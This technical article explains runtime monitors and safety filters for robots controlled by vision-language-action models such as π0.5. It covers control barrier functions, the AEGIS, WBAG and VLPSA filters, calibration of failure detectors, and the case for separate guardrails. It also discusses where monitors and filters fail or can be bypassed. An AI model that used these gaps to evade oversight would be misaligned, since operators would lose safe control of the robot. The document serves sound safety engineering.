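# Runtime monitors for robots controlled by vision-language-action models

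## How vision-language-action robots work and what a runtime monitor needs to know

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that maps camera images, the robot's joint readings and a language instruction to robot actions. Developers usually start from a vision-language model already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. Google researchers introduced the term in 2023 with a model called RT-2. *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey by Kadam and Parsa (2026), describes a field that now ranges from open models that fit on one consumer graphics card to proprietary ones that clean homes that were not in their training data.

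Most VLAs output little besides motion commands, with no prediction of how the motion will affect nearby objects or people and no warning that it is likely to fail. Engineers therefore add other components around the model. A runtime monitor scores or checks the robot's behaviour while it acts, and a safety filter changes or blocks actions before the motors carry them out. How well either works depends on the information it can get, which depends on how the VLA produces its actions.

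### From an instruction to joint motion

The model π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, is a convenient example because its developers described the whole path from camera to motor. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) ran it on wheeled robots with two six-jointed arms, a gripper on each arm and a torso that moves up and down. Four cameras supply images, with one facing forward, one facing backward and one on each wrist. The network also receives the joint angles, the gripper and torso positions, the speed of the base, and a prompt such as "put away the dishes".

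The network first writes a short text, the subtask, for instance "pick up the plate". It then computes a motion for that subtask. In symbols,

$$\pi(a_{t:t+H}, \hat{\ell} \mid o_t, \ell) = \pi(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \hat{\ell})\;\pi(\hat{\ell} \mid o_t, \ell),$$

where $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$, $\ell$ the prompt, $\hat{\ell}$ the subtask, and $a_{t:t+H}$ the action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the policy outputs in one go. ("Policy" is the general word for whatever chooses the robot's actions.) The prompt $\ell$ is missing from the factor that produces the motion. Once the network has settled on a subtask, the original request has no further influence on the chunk, so a wrong subtask can lead to a perfectly smooth motion towards the wrong object. A monitor that looked only for jerky or hesitant movement would miss it.

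π0.5 produces the chunk by flow matching. It starts with random numbers in the shape of a chunk and refines them in ten steps. At each step, a smaller set of weights, the "action expert", computes the direction in which to shift the numbers. Because the starting point is random, two runs on the same images can give different chunks, and the spread between them is one of the few signs of uncertainty available from the output alone. Other VLAs divide each movement into discrete bins and output the bins one at a time, like words in a sentence. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces this family through many recent systems. These models assign each bin a probability that a monitor can read, which flow matching does not directly provide.

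What comes out is a list of targets: poses for the arms, grippers and torso, and velocities for the base, 18 or 19 numbers in all, at a rate of 50 per second. Proportional-derivative (PD) controllers turn targets into motor effort. Such a controller pushes in proportion to the distance between the target and the present position, and damps the push according to the speed:

$$u = K_p\,(q^{*} - q) - K_d\,\dot{q}.$$

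Black and colleagues sent the network's outputs directly to these controllers, with no trajectory planner or collision detection in between. If the forearm hits a cupboard door, the arm stays far from its target, so the controller keeps pushing, up to whatever limit the hardware sets.

Kadam and Parsa collected reported inference speeds and found that π0, the predecessor of π0.5, takes about 73 milliseconds per chunk on a desktop graphics card, while the first Gemini Robotics model, which runs mostly in the cloud, takes about 250 milliseconds end to end. At 50 commands a second, a robot carries out three or four commands in the shorter interval and about twelve in the longer one. A gripper moving at half a metre per second travels about 12 centimetres in the time it takes to run twelve commands. Many systems avoid pausing by executing one chunk while the network computes the next. One such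 method, real-time chunking, leaves unchanged the commands that will run before the new chunk is ready and has the network generate the rest so that the two parts join smoothly.

A monitor that reads the network's internal state therefore gets new information only once per inference, and between inferences the robot acts on an outdated observation. A component that reads the joint encoders can run at every control step. The monitor may also have a longer memory than the policy. Kadam and Parsa note that most VLAs use only the current observation, so a log of the last thirty seconds can contain information the policy lacks, such as that the robot has just missed the same handle four times.

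The model's output shows so little sign of failure because of how the model is trained. Black and colleagues trained π0.5 by imitation, adjusting the weights to make the demonstrators' actions likely given the images and the instruction. For the last stage, they kept only successful episodes below a length limit. The imitation objective does not reward the network for recognising that an attempt is going badly. Some later models do learn from failed episodes, with a label for how good each episode or action was, but the label is used to improve the actions and does not automatically give an outside observer a failure signal.

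### The leading models in late 2026

Google DeepMind's current model is Gemini Robotics 2.5, introduced on 10 November 2026 as the company's most capable VLA (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). Physical Intelligence published π0.7 in April 2026 and began offering its latest models to outside developers in October. Qwen-VLA, from May, handles both manipulation and navigation. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 has three billion parameters and an open licence. The News International reported another open release in July, Robbyant's LingBot-VLA 2.0 (*Robbyant unveils LingBot-VLA 2.0*, 2026).

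Nobody can rank these models with much confidence. Kadam and Parsa find no benchmark that the field accepts as the measure of a VLA, and scores on LIBERO, the most widely reported simulation suite, now cluster at 97 or 98 per cent. The boundaries of the category are also becoming less clear. Google's general models Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen control robot arms by writing and running control code, which a person or a program can inspect before it runs. NVIDIA has previewed GR00T N2, which builds on a world action model, a policy that predicts future observations together with its actions.

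### Three meanings of "dynamics"

In control theory, dynamics is the rule that gives the next state from the current state and an action, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. People discussing robot safety use the word in at least three senses, so a claim that "the dynamics are known" can be badly wrong in one sense even when it is true in another.

Take a robot that has to carry a plate to the sink past a full glass. The first kind of dynamics is the arm's own motion. Textbook mechanics gives it as

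$$M(q)\,\ddot{q} + C(q,\dot{q})\,\dot{q} + g(q) = \tau + J(q)^{\top} F,$$

where $q$ are the joint angles, $M$ the arm's inertia, $C$ the terms that arise from its speed, $g$ gravity, $\tau$ the motor torques and $F$ the force from anything the arm touches ($J$ converts that force into torques at the joints). Manufacturers know the masses and lengths, so as long as $F$ is zero an engineer can predict the arm's path over the next fraction of a second quite accurately. For a VLA like π0.5 there is a shortcut. The chunk is itself a list of target poses, so a program can work out roughly what space the arm will sweep before it moves, with no access to the network's interior.

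Engineers rarely have a trustworthy equation for $F$, the behaviour of objects and contacts, which is where most of the damage of interest occurs. Whether a glass slides, tips or stays put when the plate brushes it depends on how full it is, how slippery the table is and how high up the plate touches it, and a camera measures none of these directly. Cloth, liquids and half-open drawers are harder to predict, and people are harder still because they move for their own reasons. Engineers can often avoid the problem with a cruder rule, such as keeping the arm five centimetres from the glass, which requires knowing the glass's position but nothing about its contents. Such a rule cannot govern objects the robot is supposed to touch.

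The third meaning is the policy's own forecast of what its chunk will cause, if it computes one. Most VLAs don't output such a forecast. Kadam and Parsa count only two that predict future observations among the 22 main models they compare. VLA-JEPA predicts compressed versions of future video frames, and π0.7 uses a small world model (a learned model that predicts future observations) to produce images of the next subgoal. The subtask text in π0.5 isn't a forecast, because "pick up the plate" gives a goal but not where the plate will be in two seconds. A network that acts well may still represent some consequences in its activations (the intermediate numbers between input and output), but it would take experiments to find out whether anyone can read them out reliably.

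Even a perfectly legible forecast would be primarily evidence about the policy and only secondarily about the world. Suppose the network mistakes the glass for part of the tap. Its forecast will show everything staying in place, and a monitor that relied on it would raise no alarm as the plate swung towards the glass. The forecast becomes useful when the monitor can check it against other evidence, such as the next real image. A mismatch shows that events have departed from what the policy predicted, though the glass may already have fallen by then.

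### Alarms, filters and two kinds of bad outcome

The simplest monitor computes a score from what has happened so far and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. A person or another system then has to respond. A filter takes the policy's proposed action $a$ and passes on an action $a'$, which may be the same as $a$, slightly different, or a command to stop completely. A control barrier function, which limits how fast an action may move the robot toward the boundary of a safe region, is typically part of a filter.

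A monitor needs less knowledge than a filter because it can rely on correlation. If a certain pattern of numbers tends to precede dropped plates, the monitor is useful even when nobody understands why. A filter has to choose a replacement action, so its designer needs some model of what that action will do. A false alarm from a monitor wastes an operator's time, while a needless correction from a filter can push a robot that was doing fine into a position unlike anything in the policy's training data, where the policy may then fail. Connecting a monitor to an emergency stop turns it into a crude filter, and stopping is not always safe. An arm can usually freeze in mid-air safely unless it is doing something like holding a pan over a flame, but a humanoid in mid-stride has to keep its balance.

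It also matters whether the component is there to prevent task failure, where the robot does not do what the instruction asked, or physical harm, meaning damage or injury. Either can easily happen without the other. A robot might stop in front of the sink still holding the plate, which fails the task but harms nothing. It might instead deliver the plate but knock a glass off the counter on the way, which most scoring rules would count as a success. Black and colleagues, for example, graded π0.5 on roughly the share of steps completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink earned about 50 per cent. This is a sensible measure of competence, but a broken glass would lower the score only if the glass was one of the dishes.

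This also applies to monitors, because researchers generally train and test them on labels of task success. Training on these labels doesn't reward a detector for recognizing collateral damage, and a high test score is weak evidence that it would detect any. Monitors can also have less time to react to a collision. Many task failures develop over many seconds, as the robot fumbles repeatedly until time runs out, but a collision can be over within one action chunk.

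### Levels of access

How much of the policy a monitor can read depends on who holds the model. With the least access, the monitor gets only outputs and sensor data: camera images, joint readings, action chunks, and perhaps several chunks for the same image if the budget allows repeated calls. It can still compute the arm's swept path from the chunk, and it can use a depth camera or force sensor to measure things about the scene that the VLA never received.

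At the next level, the monitor also reads activations, which requires either the weights or a provider that shares the activations. In π0.5, the network has separate positions for image patches, text and actions, and the action expert runs ten refinement steps for every chunk. A researcher has to decide which layer, position and refinement step to read, and one choice may work much better than another.

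The highest level of access adds explicit predictions, which can be future images, compressed versions of those images, or estimates of how well the task is going. The model is designed to produce these predictions, so a monitor can read them directly. More access provides more signals, but not necessarily better ones. For example, a blurred predicted image may be less useful than a reliable force reading.

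Runtime monitors may not have access to the internals of the newest commercial models. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service through which customers upload data, fine-tune the company's latest models on company-managed machines, and run them through a hosted gateway. The older π0 and π0.5 remain available on GitHub. A customer building a monitor for the newest model must therefore work with whatever the gateway returns, while academic work on activations will tend to use the older, open models. Results from one set of models may not apply to the other. Hosted inference also makes the control loop depend on a network connection, and some early users of the service had connectivity trouble, which is a reason to keep at least one safety component on the robot itself.

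### Measuring a monitor

Papers on failure detection most often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen failed episode higher than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, it is useful for comparing methods, but it doesn't show how a monitor will behave at the threshold an engineer chooses.

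Once a threshold is set, the false-positive rate is the share of successful episodes that trigger an alarm, and the true-positive rate is the share of failures that do. It is important to count episodes rather than individual checks. Suppose a monitor checks the robot 50 times a second for a minute, and each check has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm. If the checks were independent, about 95 per cent of faultless episodes would trigger at least one alarm. Real checks are far from independent, since consecutive images are nearly identical, but the false-alarm rate per episode is still higher than the rate per check.

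Detection time is the time of the first alarm, counted from the start of the episode or, more usefully, back from the moment of failure. An alarm half a second before a glass falls doesn't help much if the operator needs two seconds to react. Without detection times, a high AUROC can be misleading. Successful episodes end when the task is done, but failed ones often run until a time limit. If every success took less than 40 seconds and every failure ran the full 60, a monitor that only measured elapsed time would reach an AUROC of 1 without detecting any failure in time to help.

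Many researchers choose the threshold with conformal prediction, which uses held-out data. In one common version, they collect $n$ successful episodes that were not used to build the monitor and record the highest score in each. They then pick a tolerable false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and set the threshold to the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest of these scores. With 99 episodes and $\alpha = 0.05$, that is the 95th smallest. The highest score of a new successful episode is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5 per cent of the time, whatever the distribution of scores. With fewer than 19 episodes, the method cannot give a finite threshold at that $\alpha$.

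The guarantee covers only false alarms on successful episodes, not the share of failures caught, so even a monitor that produced random numbers would satisfy it. It also assumes that the new episode comes from the same source as the calibration episodes, meaning that their order could be shuffled without changing the probabilities. Moving a robot from a test kitchen to a customer's kitchen breaks that assumption. Even small changes can sharply affect how well the policies perform. In LIBERO-PRO, a test that Kadam and Parsa review, two models that had scored above 90 per cent fell to zero when the experimenters moved the objects slightly from their training positions, and π0.5 kept 38 per cent on one task suite. A threshold set on the undisturbed scenes would have no guarantee in the disturbed ones. Updates to the model raise the same problem. Physical Intelligence presents its ability to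 rapidly replace the models behind its service as an advantage, and for capability it probably is, but each replacement requires new calibration data.

The other difficulty is that failures are rare. Suppose a robot runs 1,000 episodes and 5 per cent of them fail. The monitor catches 80 per cent of failures and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of successes. It therefore catches 40 of the 50 failures and raises about 48 false alarms on the 950 successes, so more than half of its alarms are false. If the robot improves until only 1 per cent of episodes fail, the same monitor raises 8 true alarms and about 50 false ones. Only about one alarm in seven is then correct, although the monitor's AUROC has not changed. As the policy improves, the false-positive rate has to fall for operators to keep responding to alarms.

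These counts label each episode only by whether the task failed. If the robot knocks over a glass in one of the 950 successful episodes and the monitor reacts, that alarm counts as false.

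## AEGIS: a control barrier function placed after the policy

A filter can use geometry to prevent collisions without estimating whether the task is going well. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents such a filter, called AEGIS, for existing VLAs. AEGIS changes a motion command from the policy only if the command would bring the gripper too close to an obstacle. It requires no retraining and no access to the policy's internals. It needs a rule for how the gripper responds to commands, which is easy to write because it concerns only the arm's own motion. It also needs the obstacle's position and shape, and most of the difficulties come from this second requirement.

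### The barrier condition

Let $x$ be the state of the robot and its surroundings, and let $h(x)$ be a smooth function that is zero or positive wherever the robot is safe. For a gripper near a glass, $h$ can be the distance between them. Safety means $h$ never becomes negative. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the mathematics to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. Under mild conditions on $h$, a system that starts in the safe region stays there if and only if the rate of change of $h$ satisfies $\dot h \ge 0$ everywhere on the region's boundary.

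Nagumo's condition applies only at the boundary itself, where a fast-moving gripper would have to stop instantly. Requiring $\dot h \ge 0$ everywhere would avoid the sudden stop, but then the gripper could never get closer to the glass than it already was. A control barrier function (CBF) permits an approach whose speed shrinks with the distance:

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $u$ is the command and $\alpha$ is any strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Far from the glass the right-hand side is very negative, so almost any command satisfies the inequality. At the boundary it is zero, which gives back Nagumo's condition. If an error has already carried the gripper past the boundary, $h$ is negative and the right-hand side is positive, so the gripper has to retreat. For $h$ to count as a CBF, at least one available command must satisfy the inequality in every state.

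With $\alpha(h) = kh$, a line of calculus shows why the condition works. It says $\dot h + kh \ge 0$, and multiplying by $e^{kt}$ turns the left side into the derivative of $e^{kt}h$. That quantity can therefore never decrease, so

$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-kt},$$

which stays positive for as long as the robot runs.

To build a filter from this, suppose the state changes as $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $f$ is the motion that would happen anyway and $g$ is the effect of the command. By the chain rule, $\dot h = \nabla h^{\top} f + \nabla h^{\top} g\,u$, which is linear in $u$. The permitted commands therefore all lie on one side of a flat plane in the space of commands, and AEGIS picks the one nearest to the policy's proposal:

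$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u}\;\|u - u_{\text{vla}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

This is a quadratic program, an optimisation with a squared cost and linear constraints, which computers solve very quickly. With a single constraint and no limits on $u$ it can even be done by hand. Write the constraint as $a^{\top}u \ge b$, with $a = g^{\top}\nabla h$ and $b = -\alpha(h) - \nabla h^{\top} f$. If the proposed command satisfies it, the filter does nothing. Otherwise

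$$u_{\text{safe}} = u_{\text{vla}} + \frac{b - a^{\top}u_{\text{vla}}}{\|a\|^2}\,a.$$

The correction points along $a$, the direction in which a command increases the clearance fastest. For a gripper moving past a glass, the filter therefore removes the excess speed towards the glass and leaves the sideways motion unchanged.

### An example with AEGIS's own constants

In simulation, Hu and colleagues model the gripper's position as $\dot p = 0.2u$, so a full-speed command of $u=1$ moves it at 20 centimetres per second, and they set $\alpha(h) = 10h$. If the gripper heads straight for an obstacle at distance $h$ (in metres), then $\dot h = -0.2u$, and the condition becomes

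$$-0.2u \ge -10h, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad u \le 50h.$$

At 10 centimetres the limit is 5, so a full-speed command passes unchanged. The limit falls to 1, which is full speed, at 2 centimetres, and the filter starts cutting the command there. The limit is half speed at 1 centimetre and a tenth of full speed at 2 millimetres. If the policy keeps commanding full speed, the remaining distance shrinks from 2 centimetres as $0.02\,e^{-10t}$, reaching about 7 millimetres after a tenth of a second and 1 millimetre after three tenths.

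The simulated controller runs in steps of 50 milliseconds and holds each command for a whole step. At the permitted speed the gripper covers $0.2 \times 50h \times 0.05 = 0.5h$ per step, so it halves the remaining distance and never reaches the obstacle. With $\alpha(h) = 25h$ it would cover $1.25h$ and hit the obstacle, even though the command satisfied the inequality at the start of the step. An engineer who uses AEGIS with a controller that has longer steps therefore has to lower the constant.

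The example also shows that the filter can leave the gripper stuck. If the goal lies directly behind the obstacle and the policy commands motion straight towards it, the filter shrinks the command almost to zero and adds no sideways component. The gripper then hovers in front of the obstacle until the policy outputs a different command or the episode times out.

### From a camera image to an ellipsoid

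AEGIS has to construct $h$ from images. First, a vision-language model, GLM-4.5V, receives the instruction and a camera image and names the most critical obstacle, for instance "red milk carton". It needs the instruction because a filter that avoided every object would also keep the gripper away from the one it had to pick up. Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description, then draws boxes around possible matches, and AEGIS keeps the box with the highest confidence. AEGIS uses two depth views, one from the main camera and one from behind, to convert the boxed region into 3D points. It discards points outside the workspace and the 20 per cent farthest from the centre, keeps the largest remaining cluster, and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses it.

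Another ellipsoid, of fixed size, encloses the gripper. AEGIS places a plane against the gripper's ellipsoid and computes the signed distance from that plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid. When this distance is positive, the plane separates the two bodies, so they can't be touching. The plane can slide around the gripper's ellipsoid as the arm moves, which keeps the measured clearance from being needlessly small. The whole correction takes 0.356 milliseconds per step on a desktop graphics card, about 2% of the policy's inference time.

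Other designs obtain $h$ differently. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the policy's attention to identify the target object, which must not count as an obstacle. Some researchers learn the barrier function itself from images.

### Results on SafeLIBERO

The original LIBERO tasks rarely put anything in the arm's way, so Hu and colleagues built a harder version, SafeLIBERO. They took 16 tasks from four LIBERO suites (Spatial, Goal, Object and Long) and made two versions of each, one with an everyday object near the target and one with the object in the arm's path. Each of the 32 resulting scenarios has 50 random layouts, for a total of 1,600 episodes. A collision doesn't end an episode, so a robot can hit the obstacle and still complete the task.

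The base policy was a version of π0.5 trained on LIBERO. AEGIS raised the share of collision-free episodes from 18.7 to 77.9 per cent when the robot could only translate its gripper, and from 17.1 to 68.9 per cent with full actions, including rotation. The starting figures are low because the test was designed to provoke collisions, so they are a poor guide to how often π0.5 hits things in an ordinary kitchen.

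Task success also rose, from 50.9 to 68.1 per cent with translation only and from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent with full actions. Hu and colleagues explain that collisions often make the task fail too, for example when a toppled obstacle hides the target. The exception was the Long suite, where the robot has to complete several steps in sequence and success with full actions fell from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent.

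Three other groups reran AEGIS while testing their own filters, and their overall results are close to the original. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) found that 69 per cent of episodes with full actions were free of collisions. *WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026) found 71 per cent and *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) found 73 per cent, although each group defined a collision slightly differently. Results for task success on the Long suite conflict. The figures in *WBAG* imply a steeper fall than the original found, from about 56 to 34 per cent, while *VLPSA* reported a small rise, from 39.5 to 45.0 per cent, that could be chance. The large gain in safety is well established, but the effect on long tasks seems to depend on details of the set-up that nobody has yet isolated.

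In the reruns, the robot with AEGIS finished the task without a collision in 50 to 54 per cent of episodes. The original averages did not include this measure.

### Why collisions remain

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle, yet about 31 per cent of full-action episodes still included a collision. The proof assumes that the vision-language model has picked the right obstacle, that each ellipsoid encloses its object, and that the robot starts in a safe position. It covers only the gripper and one obstacle. AEGIS can itself break the second assumption, because it leaves out the farthest 20 per cent of the points when it fits an ellipsoid. If those points include the neck of a bottle, the ellipsoid will leave the neck exposed.

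Picking the wrong obstacle seems to cause few of the collisions on SafeLIBERO. Wilkinson and colleagues gave AEGIS the correct label in every episode, and the robot still collided in 27 per cent of them. In Agarwal's experiments a vision-language model chose the label, and in six of 624 episodes it produced the same plausible but wrong phrase, so the filter guarded a different object. These rates come from scenes with one planted obstacle, and the choice would be much harder in a cluttered kitchen.

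Agarwal tested how position errors affect the filter by shifting the hazard's ellipsoid away from its true position. The filter kept 92 per cent of its benefit with a shift of 25 millimetres and 73 per cent with a shift of 50 millimetres. The camera-based estimate was typically off by about 21 millimetres, which the filter tolerates quite well. Movement was more damaging, and only 28 per cent of the benefit remained when the hazard moved 50 millimetres after the filter had fixed its estimate. To reduce this loss, Agarwal tracks the hazard with optical flow, which follows small patches of the image from frame to frame. In a test with hazards moving 300 millimetres, a multi-link filter with tracking had collisions in 22 per cent of episodes, compared with 30 per cent with a frozen estimate and 46 per cent with no filter.

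The remaining gap in the proof is that it does not cover the rest of the arm. If the robot reaches over a glass for a plate, the gripper can clear the glass while the forearm knocks it off the table. In 2026, all three groups extended the barrier to cover more of the arm.

### Protecting the arm and whatever it holds

Agarwal's version is the closest to AEGIS. It places five ellipsoids on the gripper, wrist and forearm and adds one constraint for each to the same quadratic program. The elbow and upper arm remain uncovered. With everything else fixed, the collision rate on SafeLIBERO fell from 31.3 to 25.2 per cent. Collisions still occurred in 14 per cent of episodes when Agarwal supplied the hazard's exact shape and motion, which no real camera could provide. Agarwal also tried the filter on a small physical arm, an SO-101, while a person carried the hazard across its path. The arm touched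 the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It finished the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without, but there were too few episodes to show whether the filter reduced task completion.

Zhen and colleagues' filter, WBAG, covers every moving link and adds the grasped object once the gripper has closed on it. It combines the clearances of all these parts with a "soft minimum", a smooth function that is never larger than the smallest clearance, so keeping it positive keeps every part clear. In experiments, 97 per cent of episodes were safe when the filter protected both the whole arm and the held object. The figure fell to 78 per cent when it protected the whole arm but not the held object, and to 68 per cent when it protected only the gripper and the held object.

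VLPSA, from Wilkinson and colleagues, replaces separate shapes with a map of all the occupied space around the robot. From the map it computes $h$ by solving Poisson's equation,

$$\nabla^2 h = f \;\text{ with } f<0 \text{ in free space}, \qquad h = 0 \text{ on every obstacle surface}.$$

The solution is smooth and positive throughout free space, and one calculation covers a room full of irregularly shaped objects. The filter then enforces the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the surface of the arm and the held object. VLPSA avoided collisions in 91 per cent of SafeLIBERO episodes, and in 77 per cent when the points on the held object were left out. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles the cameras did not capture, objects slipping in the gripper, and quirks of the simulator. They also demonstrated VLPSA on a full-sized arm while a person and a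 ball repeatedly entered its workspace. The measured clearance stayed positive throughout, but they did not report the number of trials.

The table gives the full-action SafeLIBERO results as percentages of all episodes. The last column gives the share of episodes in which the robot hit nothing but failed the task. Collision definitions differ between groups, so rows are comparable within a group but only roughly between groups.

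| Group | Filter | No collision | No collision, task done | No collision, task failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal | none | 16.6 | 15.1 | 1.5 |
| Agarwal | AEGIS | 69.3 | 49.8 | 19.5 |
| Agarwal | five ellipsoids | 74.8 | 52.9 | 21.9 |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | none | 23.1 | 18.3 | 4.8 |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | AEGIS | 73.0 | 54.4 | 18.6 |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | VLPSA | 91.2 | 52.1 | 39.1 |
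| Zhen and colleagues | none | 21.3 | 19.0 | 2.3 |
| Zhen and colleagues | AEGIS | 70.9 | 51.1 | 19.8 |
| Zhen and colleagues | WBAG | 97.4 | 59.4 | 38.0 |

Better coverage nearly eliminates collisions, but the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task without a collision stays between 50 and 60 per cent. Most of the collisions that VLPSA and WBAG prevent turn into safe failures, where the robot avoids a collision but doesn't complete the task. Accepting a failed task to avoid a collision makes sense if the obstacle is a person's hand, but perhaps not if it is a cardboard box. Further work on geometry can add little to safe success on this benchmark, because fewer than 3 per cent of episodes with WBAG still involve a collision and nearly all the remaining losses are safe failures.

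### Pushing the policy into unfamiliar states

Some of these failures happen because a correction moves the robot into a state outside the policy's training data. Hu and colleagues noticed that AEGIS sometimes left the gripper higher above the table than in almost any demonstration. The policy then behaved erratically and didn't return to the goal.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, measured an extreme case. They trained diffusion policies, which generate action chunks from random noise much as π0.5 does, on three simulated tasks and added a ball moving around the table. The policies completed 91 per cent of episodes on average without a filter and 4 per cent with a CBF filter. Their alternative keeps the arm on the path the policy chose and changes only its speed. Many times a second, it computes everywhere the arm and the ball could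 reach while the arm brakes, and it starts braking if the two could meet unsafely. With this method, the policies completed about 70 per cent of episodes. Braking works well when the obstacle will move away by itself, but if a milk carton is in the path, the arm will stop in front of it and wait indefinitely.

Another approach is to correct the motion earlier. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, criticise filters like AEGIS because they check only the next action, so corrections come late and have to be large. Their method works inside the ten refinement steps by which π0.5 produces a chunk. After each step it predicts the gripper's next ten positions from the unfinished chunk and checks a version of the barrier condition for separate time steps,

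$$h_{j} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_{j-1},$$

which lets the clearance shrink by at most a fraction $\gamma$ per step. If the chunk violates the condition anywhere, the method makes the smallest change that repairs it and passes the result back to the network, which can then adapt the rest of the motion to the detour. On SafeLIBERO, 82.8 per cent of episodes were free of collisions and 81.6 per cent succeeded.

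English and colleagues compare this with 77.9 and 68.1 per cent for single-action filtering, the figures Hu and colleagues published for AEGIS with translation only. AEGIS located the obstacle with cameras, whereas English and colleagues took its position from the simulator, so the small advantage in avoidance may come entirely from better information. The gain in task success is larger and harder to explain that way. The method requires access to the refinement loop, which customers of a hosted model probably lack.

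In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) leave the filter as it is and change the training data. They reason that if a filter is going to push the arm off its usual path, the policy should have practised finishing the task from other paths. They tested this on a real arm with two tasks, putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer, with an obstacle always blocking the direct path. For each task they collected 50 ordinary demonstrations and added 150 more, which differed between training sets. In the "diverse" set, the demonstrator took curved or offset routes with nothing in the way. In the "multimodal" set, an obstacle blocked the path and the demonstrator went over it, to its left or to its right. A comparison set had 150 more ordinary demonstrations. All the filtered policies used an AEGIS-style filter.

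With ordinary data and no filter, π0.5 hit the obstacle in every episode. The filter stopped all the collisions, but π0.5 then completed only 1 of 20 episodes on each task. It completed 13 and 15 of 20 on the two tasks with diverse data, and 15 and 18 with multimodal data. With the filter, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 completed 8 of 20 on each task with ordinary data and between 14 and 18 with the other two datasets. With 20 trials per condition, π0.5's improvement over ordinary data is too large to be chance, but the difference between the diverse and multimodal sets could easily be due to chance. Each comparison used the same amount of data, so the gain must come from the variety of routes.

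Let $p_0$ be the distribution of states in the ordinary demonstrations, $p_{\nu}$ that in the new ones, and $p_{\mathbb S}$ that of the states the robot visits under the filter. Huang and colleagues use the triangle inequality to prove that if $p_{\nu}$ is closer to $p_{\mathbb S}$ than $p_0$ is, then any mixture of old and new data is also closer to $p_{\mathbb S}$ than the old data alone. The proof is correct, but it assumes the important part, that the new demonstrations resemble what happens under the filter, and the robot trials are much better evidence for that.

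The filter was still needed when the policy had been trained on varied data. When Huang and colleagues removed it on the sponge task, 80 per cent of episodes with the diverse policy and 65 per cent with the multimodal policy were free of collisions. With unfamiliar obstacles, the figures fell to 50 and 35 per cent. With the filter, every episode was free of collisions in all four cases.

### The case for separate guardrails

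Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, argue that this division of labour should be standard. They point out that even a model that behaves well on average can make a bad decision in an unfamiliar situation, and that training alone puts nothing between that decision and the motors. They want every command to pass through a guardrail that shares neither parameters nor training objectives with the policy, so that engineers can test and update it independently. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond alignment*, also call for layered guardrails, because people can trick AI-controlled robots into unsafe actions.

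In Kim and colleagues' design, a filter on motion would be only one layer. An "action gate" enforces physical limits, as AEGIS does, and a "decision gate" rejects plans that are unwise for reasons other than geometry. In one of their examples, a child walks into the path of a robot carrying a hot pan. A simple decision rule might freeze the robot while it is still holding the pan. In their design, a monitoring layer sets a keep-out region around the child, with a radius that grows with the risk of burns. The radius might be 1 metre, for example, when 0.3 metres would be enough to prevent a collision. The decision gate lets the robot continue only if the action gate can maintain that separation, and the action gate then slows the arm and steers it around the child. In this section's notation, $h$ changes from distance minus 0.3 to distance minus 1, and the rest of the filter stays the same.

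The experiments support much of this. Even after being trained to avoid obstacles, Huang and colleagues' policies were far less safe without the filter, especially with unfamiliar obstacles. Developing the filter separately also proved practical, since three groups replaced AEGIS's geometry without changing the weights of π0.5. But the word "necessary" is too strong for this evidence, because none of these experiments compares a filter with a policy that has had extensive safety training, and SafeLIBERO tests nothing like the hot pan.

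AEGIS may also be less independent of the policy than its architecture suggests, because it relies on a vision-language model to choose the obstacle, and π0.5 was itself built from one. If both models were trained on similar images, they may overlook the same obstacle, such as a glass. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this problem and ask for ways to measure how much two models' failures overlap. The simulated tests of WBAG and VLPSA don't show whether the problem can be avoided, because both received the correct object labels from the simulator. WBAG used the labels to decide which objects the robot was allowed to touch, which can't be determined from geometry alone.

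The safe failures also show a drawback of developing the filter and the policy separately. A filter designed without considering the policy can leave it unable to finish the task, and the best remedies so far adapt one to the other, through new training data or corrections during chunk generation. Kim and colleagues allow for such adaptation, which they call co-design, and suggest that policies should learn not to propose actions that the guardrail will reject. But training a policy to work with a filter gives up some of the plug-and-play convenience that made AEGIS attractive.

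Several of the filters also don't meet the requirement that no command may bypass them. Sometimes no available command satisfies every constraint, for instance when a hazard moves towards an arm that already has little room to move. In that case, Agarwal's filter sends the policy's original command to the motors. WBAG allows a violation of the barrier condition at a high penalty, which keeps the quadratic program solvable but suspends the guarantee. Römer and colleagues' braking filter handles this better because it always keeps a stopping motion that it has already checked, and uses that motion whenever it cannot verify the next motion.

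## Shields that limit which actions a policy may choose

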